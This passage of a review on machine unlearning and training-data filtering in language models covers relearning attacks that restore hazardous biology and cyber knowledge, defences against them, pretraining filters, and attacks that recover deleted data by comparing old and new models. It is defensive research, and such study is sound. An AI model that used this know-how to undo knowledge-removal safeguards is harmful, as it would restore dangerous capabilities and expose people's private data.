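RMU again left most of the birthdays recoverable, while gradient difference and training on wrong answers had recovery rates below 35%. The original model had just learned the birthdays, so it probably answered nearly all of them correctly, and a 35% recovery rate would then mean about 35% accuracy. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. If that is the accuracy to expect from a model with no knowledge of them, retraining recovered at most about 6% of the knowledge after gradient difference or training on wrong answers.

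The same two methods that failed on real history therefore nearly succeeded on invented people. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning leaves shallow changes, which later training can easily reverse. Their evidence comes from a single dataset. An earlier version contained some duplicate names with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the facts. After a reviewer's question led them to fix the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared for these two methods.

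The privacy unlearning tests TOFU and MUSE both use content added this way. If the finding holds, a good score on TOFU may overstate how well the same method would remove a phone number that was in the original training data.

Invented people are not always easy to remove, though. After unlearning, Hu's model still revealed its invented titles, and Yoon's revealed its invented names. The rounding tests suggested that added content is harder to remove, since only the added novels came back. Whether added content seems easier or harder to remove therefore depends on the test, which is reason enough to test on content from original training.

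### Defences that act on the trained model

Several teams have tried to make unlearning survive retraining. One approach is to look for weights at which small changes do no damage to the forgetting. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, write this as a contest between the developer, who chooses the weights $\theta$, and an attacker who may shift them by a small amount $\delta$:

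$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\;\ell_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

The method uses sharpness-aware minimization, a technique from work on making models generalize better. At each step, the program estimates which weight change of size $\rho$ would undo the most forgetting, then adjusts the weights so that the forgetting holds even after that change. Ordinary unlearning may stop in a narrow minimum of the forget loss, while this method searches for a wide, flat one.

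It helped, within limits. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing scores 25%:

| Retraining on examples from the forget set | NPO | NPO with flat minima |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| 20 examples, one pass | 43% | 30% |
| 20 examples, three passes | 63% | 41% |
| 60 examples, one pass | 63% | 55% |

The defended model also resisted retraining on news stories, school mathematics and film reviews better than plain NPO did. On MUSE's books and news, the defence lowered both the verbatim and knowledge scores after retraining. In those tests, exact wording came back more readily than knowledge of the content, although a novelist would be more concerned about the wording. However, the retraining examples came from the forget set, so part of any recovery may be new learning.

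Yoon and colleagues changed the forget set instead. The rigid phrasing of its questions had concentrated the unlearning on stock phrases, so they had GPT-4o reword each question in varied ways before unlearning. Gradient ascent then suppressed names and phrases about equally. After 50 steps, retraining on name questions about other authors recovered no names. The model also needed fewer unlearning steps, so it was damaged less. Its average score on the authors it was supposed to remember was 0.31, compared with 0.16 with the original forget set.

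That remedy takes little effort and should be easy to combine with others. But the retraining questions in this test kept the old fixed phrasing, which no longer resembled what the model had unlearned. An attacker could reword their questions too. The gain also may not carry over to books, because a novel has no stock answer phrase to break up.

*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) describes CLReg, a method that adds a term to the training loss to push the model's internal representation of the forget set away from that of the retain set. They retrained unlearned TOFU models on 40 forget-set examples for 64 steps and measured how much of the removed content returned over the course of training. Adding CLReg to gradient difference cut this measure from 0.38 to 0.13. CLReg also helped SimNPO, which without it had regained, within 32 steps, 53% of what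 unlearning removed. It made no useful difference for NPO, because NPO had barely relearned anything. Tang and Khanna write that "CLReg slows relearning rather than preventing it".

NPO's strong result here offers limited reassurance, because the test used information about invented authors that had been added by fine-tuning, and the attacker had 40 examples. When NPO was used to remove hazardous knowledge learned in original training, retraining on a larger set completely reversed the unlearning.

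### Changing what retraining seldom touches

That last result comes from *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of which changes retraining undoes. The thousands of numbers in a layer's activations vary together, and a few directions account for most of the variation. These dominant directions tend to reflect what many texts have in common, while the remaining minor directions hold more of what is specific to each text.

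Ordinary unlearning mostly changed the dominant directions, and retraining often reversed over 90% of the change there. A simplified mathematical model explains why. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the amount of variation along direction $k$ and $T$ is the number of retraining steps, the share of the change that retraining reverses is about

$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $c$ is a constant. Take a direction that is 95% restored after 100 steps. A direction with a hundredth of the variation would be only 3% restored by then, and would need 10,000 steps to reach 95%. Xiao and colleagues argue that in practice it may never get there, because the training signals from different texts cancel out along minor directions.

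Their method therefore removes the dominant directions from the calculation before computing the forget loss, so that unlearning has to work on the minor ones. They got the best results by adding it to two existing techniques. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain parts of the network away from their original values, and CIR filters shared patterns out of each update to the weights. The test was Deeb and Roger's design, with four fifths of the facts for retraining and one fifth held out. These are the results for hazardous biology on Llama 3.1 8B:

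| Method | Before retraining | After retraining | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0% | – | 65.1% |
| NPO | 25.9% | 66.7% | 51.9% |
| NPO with flat minima | 29.2% | 61.9% | 53.4% |
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| The same, aimed at minor directions | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

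The strongest resistance any of these defences showed on hazardous knowledge was a score of 26.4% after retraining, and the model kept nearly all its general knowledge. Corrected for guessing, the model recovered about 4% of the original model's score without retraining. On cybersecurity it scored 31.6%, a recovery of about 20%. Flat minima gave small and inconsistent gains against this larger attack.

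Most of the improvement on biology came from CIR, which other researchers had developed earlier. The new method contributed 3.3 points, which is roughly one question, since each held-out fifth of the 144-question biology set has about 29. The new method's effect was clearer on cybersecurity, where it lowered accuracy after retraining from 37.2% to 31.6%, and on biology with RMU and CIR, where accuracy fell from 47.6% to 39.5%. The method also depends on treating the average activation separately. When the researchers left out this step, biology accuracy after retraining rose to 35.4%, worse than with CIR alone.

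The retraining also used few questions, about 115 (four fifths of 144), compared with 628 in Deeb and Roger's experiment. Xiao and colleagues did test a stronger attacker, who had the original model and trained the unlearned one to reproduce the original's internal activity on the known facts. Biology accuracy reached only 28.0%. A real attacker who had the original model would simply use that model instead. They left tests of rounding and specially built prompts for later work.

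### When a model fails to recover

Deeb and Roger warn that their test could miss facts if an unlearning method hid each one in a different part of the model. Retraining on 628 of the facts would then uncover only those 628, and the other 157 would stay hidden in the model.

This warning applies fairly strongly to the minor directions. A defence that targets what is peculiar to each text may well hide facts one by one, and the model would then pass the test while still containing them. The results don't rule this out. One could check by hiding facts along minor directions in a model known to contain them, as Deeb and Roger did with the two halves of the network, and seeing whether retraining recovers them.

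For some purposes that distinction hardly matters. If the concern is how much effort an attack takes, a sensible pass mark is the effort needed to teach the same material to a model that never had it. Once recovery takes that much effort, the attacker gains nothing from what remains in the weights. A novelist can settle for less, since few readers would assemble a training set and rent a computer to recover her book. A company that sells fine-tuning can also limit how much training a customer does and watch for suspicious uploads, so a defence that withstands retraining on 60 examples has some value to it.

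An attacker with an open-weight model can choose how much to retrain it. Six passes over 628 short questions is very little training compared with the trillions of tokens the model was trained on, so even a defence that slowed recovery tenfold would barely inconvenience a determined attacker.

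## Models trained without the content

The defences against retraining all start from a model that has already learned the material. A developer can instead leave the material out of the training data, but may miss some copies, and the model may learn the same thing from the remaining data.

### Licensed photographs

CommonCanvas, the 2023 image generator that still draws Mickey Mouse, was trained on about 70 million licensed photographs. That is a small fraction of what commercial generators used at the time, yet human raters judged its pictures comparable to those of Stable Diffusion 2.

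Training on licensed photographs also gave Disney only limited protection, because a tourist who licenses a holiday photograph cannot license the cartoon character in it. To exclude Mickey Mouse, the developers would have had to search the photographs for him, which is concept removal rather than the deletion of a known file. Many of the photographs also lacked usable captions, so the developers used another model to write them. That model had been trained on ordinary web images, so its captions may have introduced some influence from unlicensed pictures.

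### Opt-outs and skipped words

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two Swiss language models intended to respect the wishes of website owners. The models have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and were trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages not to copy. The team collected these instructions in January 2025 and applied them to older copies of the web. If a newspaper first blocked AI crawlers in 2024, the team removed its pages from 2019 too. They also filtered out personal details such as contact information.

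Leaving out the content seems to reduce performance only modestly. A companion study, *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), found almost no loss of general knowledge from respecting opt-outs, though models trained without the major publishers' content did worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine. Apertus came close to the best results among models with public training data and code.

An opt-out covers a website, however, and not a work. A novelist can block crawlers from her own site but not from a fan site that quotes her. For text that stays in the data, the Apertus team used a variant of the "goldfish loss", which leaves some tokens out of the training calculation:

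$$\ell_{\text{goldfish}}=-\frac{1}{\sum_i G_i}\sum_i G_i\,\log\Pr(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

Here $G_i$ is 0 if token $x_i$ is skipped and 1 otherwise. Skipped tokens stay in the model's input, but the model is never trained to predict them. When generating the passage, it therefore has to guess them, and a wrong guess usually makes the text that follows depart from the original. A hash of the preceding tokens decides which ones to skip, so every exact copy of a passage has the same gaps and the model can't learn the missing tokens from another copy.

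*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested the goldfish loss on books from Project Gutenberg, skipping 2% of tokens. After seeing a text 128 times, an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters could reproduce 500 tokens almost perfectly from the 50 before them. Its overlap score, where 1 means identical, was above 0.95 for most texts. Models trained with the goldfish loss stayed below 0.4 and did about as well on general benchmarks. Apertus scored about 0.18, roughly the baseline for text a model has not memorized.

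Those results are good for long passages, but the 50-token test common in copyright research is harder to pass. If the loss skips 2% of tokens roughly at random, about 36% of 50-token passages ($0.98^{50}$) contain no skipped token, so the method doesn't directly protect them. Quotations of a famous passage that differ slightly in wording can also have different tokens skipped, so the model may still learn the whole passage from several copies. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024), which introduced the method, does not guarantee that it prevents memorization.

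The goldfish loss also protects only a text's exact wording. A model that skips one token in fifty during training can still learn the plot of a novel or the method in a virology paper. The technique may be enough for a novelist worried about copying, but it does almost nothing to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of a model.

### Limiting what any one page can teach

Differential privacy does come with a guarantee. At each training step, the program caps how far any one example can move the weights, then adds enough random noise to hide most of what remains. Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, entirely in this way. For any stretch of 1,024 tokens in the training data, and any outcome,

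$$\Pr[\text{outcome with it}]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{outcome without it}]+\delta$$

with $\varepsilon=2$ and $\delta\approx 1.1\times10^{-10}$. Suppose a model that never saw a man's phone number would produce it, by pure luck, once in ten billion attempts. If one stretch of the training data contains the number, the chance can rise to at most

$$e^{2}\times10^{-10}+1.1\times10^{-10}\approx 8.5\times10^{-10}$$

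That is still less than one in a billion. If ten stretches contain it, the guaranteed limit rises to about 6%, which would not reassure him. The goldfish paper also criticizes differential privacy for failing when a document appears many times.

Google gave VaultGemma 50-token prompts from its training data and detected no memorization. However, by Google's own comparison, the model performs only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. A company is unlikely to accept such weak performance in a chatbot that has to compete with others, although it might in a small model trained on medical records.

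The guarantee covers each page of a novel separately. The exact wording of an obscure page probably occurs only once, so the guarantee protects it strongly, but the model may well learn the hero's name, which occurs on every page.

### Leaving out dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough experiment on hazardous knowledge in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each, some with biology text that could help someone make a weapon and others without it, using a two-stage filter to remove the text.

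1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from the 24,453 documents that accompany WMDP's biology questions. A simple search then flagged every training document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total.
2. A small classifier read the flagged documents and decided which ones to drop.

In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage, a classifier, and dropped everything the first stage had flagged. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

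O'Brien and colleagues also found a flaw in WMDP's biology questions: someone who knows no biology can score 46% by always picking the longest answer. Scores somewhat above chance (25%) in other unlearning studies may therefore reflect test-taking skill as well as leftover knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that never shows the model the options together and instead measures the probability the model assigns to each one. The filtered models scored at chance on this harder version, and they showed no visible loss of ability outside biology.

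The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on the WMDP documents for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took 17 hours on two high-end graphics chips. By comparison, Deeb and Roger had used only 628 short facts to recover most of what unlearning had hidden. The filtered models resisted learning the material for more than ten times as long as models with the best protections added after training.

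Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a protection that, like RMU, disrupts a model's internal activity on hazardous text. The same training did not change the filtered models' scores, which is strong evidence that they had little hidden knowledge to recover.

O'Brien and colleagues don't present 10,000 steps as a high barrier. Anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run many more, and the 305 million tokens involved are only about 1/1,800 of the models' training data. They think good training material may be the bottleneck, since WMDP and its documents cost over $200,000 to produce. Material for a real weapon might be harder to collect, though how much an attacker would need is unknown.

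### When the user supplies the paper

The filtered models could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Both filtered and unfiltered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

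How much this matters depends on what the attacker lacks. Someone who can find the right paper doesn't need a model to recite it, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, but may need help understanding it. Filtering doesn't stop a model from giving that help. A company with a closed model could use this by connecting vetted biologists to a database of the removed papers and giving everyone else the model without the database.

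The researchers also added false biology to the training data, hoping that a model trained on false information would be harder to correct than one that merely lacked the information. This didn't work, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models picked up enough biological vocabulary to guess better.

### Filtering word by word

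Dropping whole documents can miss short pieces of unwanted text. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on pages selected to be in English, but the model learned some French from phrases quoted in them. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). As a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, they tried to remove medicine while keeping the rest of biology. They used a classifier to find medical words and phrases, then replaced these with a blank marker that the model was not trained to predict.

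Their measure of success is how much computing the filter wastes. If $L(C)$ is the error on medical text of a model trained with computing $C$, the slowdown is the number $s$ for which

$$L_{\text{filtered}}(C)=L_{\text{unfiltered}}(C/s)$$

For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, $s$ was about 30 when they dropped documents and over 7,000 when they blanked out tokens. In the second case, a much smaller model trained on the unfiltered data could have matched the filtered model's performance on medical text with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. The slowdown grew with model size. The filtered models lost a little ability in biology and no measurable ability in other subjects.

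Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until their performance matched that of an unfiltered model. They compared these models with a model that had learned medicine before RMU was applied to it.

| Method (1.8 billion parameters) | Fine-tuning text needed to catch up, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Dropping documents | 1.5 times |
| Letting the model read medical tokens but not learn to predict them | 3 times |
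| Blanking out medical tokens | 13 times |

Dropping documents did only slightly better than unlearning here, while in O'Brien's experiment it did more than ten times better. The two studies used different subjects, filters, measures and comparison methods, so their results don't strictly conflict, but a developer shouldn't assume that "ten times harder" applies to filtering in general. Larger models also needed proportionally less fine-tuning to catch up. This trend was worse for RMU, but it is a concern for filtering too, because the models people worry about are thousands of times larger than these.

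Models can learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered from their training data, contrary to one objection to filtering. After refusal training, models trained with medical tokens blanked out refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and still answered ordinary ones. Rathi and Radford suspect that models can easily tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Models trained with whole documents removed did badly, refusing ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones.

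### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model, but kept general programming material. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reported that the company did this because it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

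Moonshot also trained a version with the hacking material left in. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes a test in which the model gets a program's source code, the program itself and a short hint, and has to exploit a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel to run arbitrary code. Within three attempts, the version with the hacking material solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released version solved 81.0%.

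Leaving out the hacking material doubled the share of failed tasks, from 9.5% to 19%, but a model that breaks into real software four times out of five is still a capable attacker. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the older Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3% of the tasks. The new training added 57 points with the hacking material and 48 without it, so about five sixths of the gain came from the rest of the new training.

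Kimi K3.1 Pro, however, is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so it was not trained from scratch without the content. According to Maier, Moonshot removed security data from the general training that followed the initial training, and from reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and a program rewards success. Whatever K3 had learned about hacking in its initial training remained in the weights that Moonshot started from.

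### Why biology and hacking came out differently

A likely reason for the gap is that WMDP's biology questions test facts, while Moonshot's test measures a skill. The mutations that let a bird flu virus spread between mammals can't be deduced from a general textbook. Few documents outside virology mention them, so once the filter removes the documents that do, a model has little left to learn them from. Exploiting a flaw in the Linux kernel mostly requires understanding memory, compilers and the habits of C programmers. Ordinary programming data is full of this, and training a model to find bugs so it can fix them is close to training it to find them for an attack.

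This is consistent with Barez and colleagues' concern that a model can rebuild an ability from the knowledge it kept. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as unresolved whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as hacking is to cyber defence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

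But the two experiments differ in other ways that could also explain much of the gap:

| | *Deep Ignorance* | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| When the developer left the data out | From the start of training | In later training of an existing model |
| Size | 6.9 billion parameters | About 3 trillion parameters |
| What the filter spared | Documents without the flagged terms | All general programming |
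| What the main test supplied | A question | Source code, the program and a hint |

The last row matters because Moonshot's test is open-book, and the filtered biology models also did well when given the relevant abstract. A fair comparison would need either a biology test in which the model solves a practical problem with the papers available, or a large programming model trained from scratch without security material. Until someone runs one of these experiments, the Kimi result supports the idea that models rebuild skills from related data but does not establish it.

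O'Brien and colleagues make a related distinction between knowledge and tendencies such as writing toxic text, which requires no rare facts. Other teams had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into producing it.

### Cheaper ways to retrain

A developer who gets a removal request after training can retrain the model from scratch without the content, but doing this every week is impractical. Bogen and colleagues mention collecting requests and handling many of them in one retraining, which lowers the cost but makes people wait longer for removal.

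Another approach is to plan for deletion by splitting the data. The developer trains a separate model on each portion and combines their predictions. A request then requires retraining only the models whose portions contain the unwanted text, and the result is as certain as full retraining. With $S$ portions and $k$ copies scattered at random, the expected share to retrain is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^{k}$$

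If the training data is split into 20 portions and a separate model is trained on each, removing a phone number that appears on a single page means retraining 5% of the system. Removing a passage quoted on 20 websites means retraining about 64%, and removing the papers behind a whole field would mean retraining all of it. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which is a serious handicap for a chatbot.

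Going back to an earlier saved copy of a single model has a similar limit. If an unwanted text appears once, at a random point in training, the developer can keep half the training on average. If it appears nine times, its first appearance will on average come a tenth of the way through, and the developer will have to repeat nine tenths of the training. Both methods work much better for the man with the phone number than for the novelist or the official.

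A developer can also confine unwanted content to weights that are easy to delete. In gradient routing, training on text marked as hazardous changes only a reserved part of the network, which the developer sets to zero after training. Rathi and Radford note that this could tolerate imperfect labelling, because a model that already stores dangerous biology in the reserved part may also store unlabelled passages there. Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this method on small models trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the deleted biology took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after RMU. A developer could also keep the full version for vetted customers, but would have to guard it.

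Distillation starts from a model that has already gone through unlearning. This model may still hold the content in its weights, but the content no longer appears in its outputs. The developer trains a fresh model to imitate those outputs, so the fresh model has little opportunity to learn the content. Lee and colleagues (2025) found that this could match a model trained only on harmless data. To reduce the computing needed, they also tried partly scrambling the old model's weights with random noise before the imitation training. This came close to the robustness of full retraining with 60% to 80% of the computing.

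The evidence for distillation comes from models with at most 500 million parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues note that the attacks ran for no more than 500 fine-tuning steps. The method also depends on how completely the removed content is absent from the first model's outputs. If the first model still gives the correct answer a slightly higher probability than it should, the new model may learn to do the same.

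Distillation meets some removal demands better than others. A biosecurity official would care only that the knowledge is hard to recover. A novelist who objects to any use of her book could still complain that the new model was trained on the outputs of a model trained on it.

### Who else a deletion exposes

Even perfect removal of some people's data can harm others by exposing theirs. When Borkar and colleagues retrained models without email addresses that earlier versions had leaked, the new models leaked other people's addresses. Carlini and colleagues found a similar effect in image classifiers in 2022 and called it the privacy onion effect. When they removed the examples most vulnerable to a privacy attack, some previously safe examples became vulnerable.

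This may be partly because how strongly a model memorizes one example depends on the others in its training data. An unusual example stands out more after the developer removes others like it. A company that honours a deletion request should therefore test the new model for everyone's details, not just those of the person who made the request. It may have to repeat the test after every batch of requests, since each batch changes whose details stand out.

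The person who asked for deletion faces a different risk if someone still has the older model. Suppose the old model, when asked for his phone number, gives the right one 1% of the time and a common placeholder number 2% of the time. An attacker who sees only those answers can't tell which is real. The retrained model still gives the placeholder 2% of the time but almost never gives the real number. By comparing the two models, the attacker can tell which number the developer deleted.

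Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* that comparing a model's predictions before and after exact retraining can help an attacker extract the deleted text. They used the differences to steer generation towards that text, and in some cases extracted twice as much as with the old model alone. A company with a closed model can reduce the risk by withdrawing the old version when it releases the new one and by hiding the model's output probabilities from users. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so publishing a corrected version may draw attention to the content someone wanted removed.
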